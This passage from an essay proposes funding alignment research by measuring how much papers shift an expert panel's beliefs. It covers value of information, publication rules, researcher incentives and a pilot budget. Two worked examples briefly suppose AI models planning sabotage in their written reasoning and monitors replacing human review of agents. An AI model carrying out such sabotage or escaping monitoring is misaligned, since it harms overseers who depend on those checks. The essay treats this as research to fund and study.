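Whatever the averages show, the organiser should interview readers of the few papers on which the two measures differ most. A paper that greatly changed the panel's beliefs but that nobody cited may have persuaded people to stop working on something. If a paper has many citations and no effect on belief, it may be a useful tool, or researchers may just cite it as background in their introductions.

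## Using belief-change scores in funding decisions

A funder can use belief-change scores to reward finished papers or to choose among proposals. For a finished paper, she uses the shift the panel reported. A proposal has no result yet, so she has to estimate the shift from the results the panel thinks are possible.

Rewarding finished papers is simpler, but it partly rewards luck. In the lie-detection example, the paper would score 0.066 bits if the probe passed its test (moving the panel from 40% to 55%) and 0.031 bits if it failed (moving the panel from 40% to 30%), although the team would have done the same work. The chance of a pass is 40%, so the average score is 0.045 bits. If the funder bases the prize on that average whatever the result, the prize gives the team no reason to prefer a pass. But this would not reward a discovery that nobody listed in advance, so the funder might base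 most of the prize on the average and the rest on the panel's reported shift.

### Expected learning from a proposal

The same average works for comparing proposals. It extends the formula that McCaslin and colleagues used for choosing questions to any number of possible results *r*:

$$\text{expected shift} = \sum_r P(r)\,D\big(\text{belief after } r\,\|\,\text{belief now}\big)$$

For a quantity, Mikhaeil and Green average the Wasserstein-2 distance in the same way. Suppose the community's prior is a bell curve with standard deviation *σ₀*, and the study would narrow it to *σ₁*. Nobody can say in advance which way the mean will move, but its expected squared movement is *σ₀²* − *σ₁²*. Adding the squared change in the standard deviation gives

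$$E[W_2^2] = (\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2) + (\sigma_0-\sigma_1)^2 = 2\sigma_0(\sigma_0-\sigma_1)$$

The expected squared distance is at most 2*σ₀²*, even for a perfect study, so the expected distance is at most about 1.4 times the prior's standard deviation. If the community is already fairly sure of the answer and its beliefs are sound, it won't learn much from any study of the question.

The calculation changes if someone has good reason to think the community is wrong. In Mikhaeil and Green's example, the consensus prior for an effect has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. An expert who suspects that earlier studies were biased has a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. To predict what a new study will find, the funder gives this expert's prior a weight of *w* and the consensus prior a weight of 1 − *w*.

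Suppose a pilot would estimate the effect with a standard error of 1, and a study with sixteen times as much data would have a standard error of 0.25. If the community updates its consensus prior by Bayes' rule, the expected Wasserstein-2 distances are as follows:

| Weight on the dissenter | Pilot | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 100% | 1.84 | 3.45 |

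A funder who gives the dissenter's view a weight of about 40% should expect to learn as much from the pilot as she would expect to learn from the large study if she ignored the dissenter. If the dissenter is right, the pilot's estimate will probably be well below 3, and even a rough estimate near 0 would surprise the community.

Mikhaeil and Green also let the funder assume that the dissenter's argument will persuade the community, so that the community no longer starts from the consensus. If the funder puts all the weight on the dissenter, the expected distance for the pilot is 3.4. But moving from the consensus to the dissenter's prior is a distance of √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 before anyone collects data, so the pilot would get credit for a change in beliefs that the argument caused. To separate the two effects, the funder can have the panel read the argument and answer again before the pilot begins.

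Setting *w* is a matter of judgement, but the dissenter's earlier priors will help if the funder has kept them on file.

### When a change of belief is worth money

A study can be expected to shift beliefs a lot and still be worth nothing to a funder if no result would change her decision. Suppose she is considering a study of whether AI models' written reasoning reveals planned sabotage. The panel puts the probability that it does at 50%, and would move to 80% or 20% after seeing the results. She is also deciding whether to spend $1 million on a programme to monitor this reasoning. The programme is worth $10 million to her if the reasoning does reveal planned sabotage and nothing if it doesn't. She should pay for it at any probability above 10%, so she will fund it whatever the study finds.

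Another study would test a monitor that could replace the people who review an AI agent's work. Relying on the monitor would save the company $1 million if it is reliable and cost $19 million if it isn't, so the company should switch only if its credence that the monitor is reliable is above 95%. The panel's credence is 94%. The test has a 75% chance of success. A success would raise the credence to 97%, and a failure would lower it to 85%. After a success, switching is worth an expected $400,000 (97% of $1 million, less 3% of $19 million). The company wouldn't switch otherwise, so seeing the result before deciding is worth 75% of $400,000, or $300,000.

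| | Study of written reasoning | Test of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Possible moves | 50% to 80% or 20% | 94% to 97% or 85% |
| Expected shift | 0.28 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Effect on the decision | None | The company switches after a success |
| Value of information | $0 | $300,000 |

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) gives the general reason. When someone has a limited number of options, each option is best over a range of beliefs, and news that leaves her belief in the same range is worthless to her. In the example, that range was 10% to 100%.

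The study of written reasoning might still help a laboratory with other options, or matter for a decision that nobody has thought of yet. The expected shift is a rough guide to that wider usefulness. If an applicant can name a decision, the person who will make it, and the credence at which that person would choose differently, the funder should confirm this with the decision-maker and then calculate the value of information instead.

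Journals face a similar choice when they decide what deserves readers' attention. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, assume that a journal should publish a finding only if it improves the public's decision by more than the cost of that attention, *c*. If the decision is a matter of degree, such as setting a tax rate, and the harm from an error grows with its square, the journal should publish an estimate *X* with standard error *S* when

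$$|X-\mu_0| \ge \left(1+\frac{S^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right)\sqrt{c}$$

where *μ₀* and *σ₀* are the mean and standard deviation of the prior. Suppose readers expect a catch rate of 45%, give or take 20 points, and √*c* is 5 points. A study with a standard error of 10 points then has to differ from 45% by at least 6.25 points, and one with a standard error of 20 points has to differ by at least 10. If the decision is a plain yes or no, only findings that favour switching are worth publishing, however far the others move beliefs.

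Frankel and Kasy's online appendix (2020) gives a funder reason to be cautious about rewarding large shifts in belief. A journal that wants to reduce uncertainty should use the rule above, but one that wants its published estimates to be close to the truth should publish those nearest the prior mean, because among equally precise studies the most surprising estimates are, on average, the furthest from the truth. Frankel and Kasy also prove that published estimates are biased whenever the chance of publication depends on the estimate. A funder who rewards large shifts should therefore publish the results of every project she supported, including those that changed nobody's mind.

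### Work that the score undervalues

A funder could reward the makers of datasets and software with a share of the scores of papers that use them. If 20 papers that used a dataset scored 0.10 bits each and its makers received 10%, they would earn 0.2 bits. The 10% is arbitrary, though, and papers would have to declare which tools were essential. A separate budget for tools, allocated by how many teams use each one, is easier to run.

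Replications are at a disadvantage mainly if the funder waits for their results before scoring them. In the earlier example of an unlikely discovery, a positive result raised the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 64%, which scores 1.24 bits. An equally reliable replication that also succeeds raises it to 97% and scores only 0.46 bits. But before it was run, the original experiment had an expected shift of just 0.21 bits, because it would probably find nothing. The replication's expected shift before it is run is 0.43 bits. A funder choosing between proposals by expected shift would therefore put the replication first, while one awarding prizes by reported shift would favour the original.

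Scoring each paper separately can also undervalue slow lines of work. Suppose ten papers on one technique each raise the panel's credence by two points, from 30% to 50% in all. Their divergences add up to 0.012 bits, about a tenth of the 0.126 bits that a single paper would score for the same change. The two totals match only on average, so a team that made steady progress can still get too little credit. To avoid this, the funder can survey the panel at the start and end of a three-year programme and score the whole change. She can then divide the money among the papers by asking the panel which ones mattered, or by scoring each step against the final belief, as Knuteson does.

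New concepts are the hardest to score, because nobody can have a credence in a claim that nobody has formulated. The organiser could show panellists the new definition first, ask for their credences, and only then show them the evidence. That would measure how much panellists learned from the evidence but give no credit for the concept. To test the concept itself, she could randomly choose half the panel to read the definition, then ask everyone to predict the results of forthcoming experiments. If the concept is useful, the people who read the definition should forecast better. Some concepts take years to prove useful, and for those a funder's best option is probably a retrospective prize awarded by experts.

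Null results would do better in funding decisions based on belief-change scores than they do now. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues. Positive results appeared in 96% of 152 standard papers, but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the result. A belief-change score doesn't favour positive results in this way. If a panel gives an effect 70% credence, a careful null result that lowered the credence to 20% would score 0.77 bits, while a positive result that raised it to 90% would score only 0.17. A null result from a study too small to detect anything would rightly score close to zero.

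A null result that everybody expected also gets a low score, though it may deserve a higher one. Frankel and Kasy consider a case where the public acts again after a later study. In that case, publishing a precise null result now can prevent a later mistake, because people who have seen it are less easily misled by a noisy positive result.

### How authors would adapt

Researchers will respond to any rule that determines their income. A PhD candidate in astronomy, asked in an interview about splitting work into several papers, explained that a team could first publish the detection of an object and analyse it in a later paper. *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) notes that this order is normal in the candidate's young field, but the candidate also said that "now it just becomes more and more about publishing". Paying a bonus for each paper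 above some score would encourage alignment researchers to split their work in the same way, which a funder can avoid by scoring whole projects instead.

Teams might also look for topics on which the panel is divided. If everyone is at 50% on a claim, an experiment that settles it scores 1 bit. If half the panel is at 10% and the other half at 90%, the same experiment scores an average of 1.74 bits, because the beliefs of those who were confidently wrong change more. Settling an important dispute is a good use of money, but teams could also pick a trivial one or exaggerate how much experts disagree. The funder should decide which questions matter before inviting proposals, and limit how much a team can earn from any one question.

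Overselling is a more familiar problem. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* also cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations for fluids. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison. A panel with an hour to read an alignment paper could miss a weak comparison too. The funder can pay someone outside the team to write the summary that panellists read, with the methods and main tables attached. She can also hold back half of any prize until the panel answers again a year later, and pay it only if the change in belief has lasted. If a question is about a particular model, she should use the dated version of the question, so that a team doesn't lose money because its model went out of date.

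A fixed cutoff makes exaggeration more tempting. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2025) presents a model of academic publishing in which researchers whose results fall just short of a cutoff manipulate them to reach it. The best rule in the model raises the cutoff for guaranteed publication and gives results just below it a chance of publication, set so that manipulation brings no net gain. A funder could use a lottery in the same way, or replace the cutoff with a prize that rises gradually with the score. If a paper earns $50,000 for scoring at least 0.20 bits and nothing otherwise, a team at 0.19 can gain $50,000 by exaggerating its score by 0.01 bits. If the prize instead rises steadily from nothing at 0.10 bits to $50,000 at 0.30, the same exaggeration gains the team $2,500.

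Jagadeesan and Viviano don't try to eliminate manipulation. Rewarding only a study's design would remove the reason to manipulate results, but a journal that did this would direct readers to many findings that affect no decision. They also find that requiring burdensome safeguards can discourage researchers from doing a study, which is a reason to keep the rules for a small alignment grant simple.

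The most harmful way for a team to respond to score-based funding would be to keep results from the panel until the final survey. Suppose a seminar raises the panel's average belief in a claim from 20% to 45%, and the paper then raises it to 60%. If the organiser collects priors just before publication, the paper scores 0.07 bits. If the team had cancelled the seminar, the paper would have scored 0.55 bits, about eight times as much, although the field would have learned the same thing later.

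Frankel and Kamenica prove that their valid scores, which include the Kullback-Leibler divergence, are the only payment schemes that never give people a reason to delay releasing information. But a team would still have a reason to delay if the funder scored the belief change from its paper and not from an earlier seminar. She should therefore collect priors when she awards the grant, and count what people learn from the project's talks and preprints. If she uses a control group, she should leave out members who have heard about the results, so that the team isn't penalised for sharing early.

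Tracking such releases takes work. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) was meant to exclude papers whose results were already public, and it reports early disclosures in seminar abstracts, presentation slides, a programme report and a preprint on another part of the same experiment. Authors can list their own early releases in a minute or two, and under these rules they have no reason to hide them.

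### How alignment funders assess grants now

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a rough tally from public information, estimates that Coefficient Giving donated $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026.

Funders mostly choose grants by expert judgement. For the first round of its Alignment Project, the UK's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. The research organisation FAR.AI says on its *Grantmaking* page that it lacks the capacity to evaluate open applications, so it considers only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records.

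Some funders check how accurate their judgements were. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy's staff attach probabilities to grant outcomes, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that the person who made a prediction usually scores it too, and that the scored predictions may not be representative. These records also measure how well staff predict what a grantee will do, not whether anyone learned from the grantee's work.

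The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, goes further by linking evaluations to future budgets. SFF gives about 40 people budgets for quick grants, and evaluators in a later funding round judge what each grant was worth. In its example, Alice has $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant. The evaluators value the grant at $33,000, on a scale where the most valuable dollar in the round counts as one dollar. Tallinn chooses to pay back three times that value, so Alice receives $99,000, which raises her remaining budget from $150,000 to $249,000. *Lightcone Commons*, which announces a platform for several funders, similarly encourages them to give larger budgets to people whose past grants earned high ratings from evaluators.

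These systems need someone to judge what a past grant was worth, and evaluators currently do this by forming an overall opinion. For research grants, a belief-change score could be part of their evidence, and they could override it when a grant produced a dataset or a new concept.

Alignment funders have surveyed people about topics other than belief change. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya reports that her team at Coefficient Giving ran surveys in 2020 and 2023 asking what had influenced people's careers, partly to evaluate the team's grants. Of 329 respondents in 2023, 60% named a programme or organisation the team was funding among their four main influences. This is useful evidence about training programmes, though it relies on people's memories of what influenced them.

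In 2023, before Open Philanthropy invited proposals for measuring what language models can do, a staff member asked 47 fairly senior people who worked on AI risk whether funding such work would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. The survey covered one decision, and nobody appears to have repeated it once the research was done. A critic argued that someone independent should have run it, because the answers were not anonymous and the staff member had a lot of influence over funding in the field. The same objection would apply to any funder that asked researchers how much its grants had taught them.

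No alignment funder appears to have surveyed researchers before and after its grantees' results.

### What a pilot would cost

A funder could try the method on 20 papers with 15 panellists, slightly more than the twelve people who evaluated applications for SFF in its 2025 round. The budget below assumes that each panellist spends an hour on each paper, including both surveys, and that panellists earn $100 an hour and the organisers $75.

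| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Panellists' reading and answers (15 people, 20 papers) | 300 | $30,000 |
| Writing and testing questions (8 hours per paper) | 160 | $12,000 |
| Recruiting, reminders and analysis | 120 | $9,000 |
| A third survey after six months (10 minutes per paper) | 50 | $5,000 |
| Payments for accurate answers to result questions ($20 per person per paper) | | $6,000 |
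| Thorough checks of two papers drawn by lot (80 hours each at $100, plus $2,000 each for computing) | 160 | $20,000 |
| Total | 790 | $82,000 |

The budget comes to $4,100 per paper. It does not cover a control group, and paying 15 more people to reread old papers would add about $30,000. To avoid that cost, the 15 panellists could take turns as the control group, with five serving for each paper and the other ten reading it.

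The pilot would be cheap for a large funder. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, so the pilot's $82,000 cost is about 0.05% of one year's grants. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and pays evaluators 2% of what they direct, which could total up to $500,000. The pilot would take about 2% of the budget of a funder with $4 million a year, who could reasonably skip the thorough checks or share the cost with others.

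Fifteen readers can separate papers that taught the panel a lot from papers that taught it little, but they can't produce a reliable ranking. With the spreads assumed earlier (0.2 bits between papers and 0.3 bits of leftover variation), two papers' scores must differ by about 0.21 bits for the difference to be statistically significant. Fewer than half of all pairs would differ by that much.

The funder should therefore use the pilot mainly to learn whether the method works, and award little or no money based on its scores. She should write down beforehand what would make her give up. For example, she might stop if more than three panellists fail to return, if the questions for more than four papers can't be resolved, or if the scores would not have changed her mind about any of the 20 grants.
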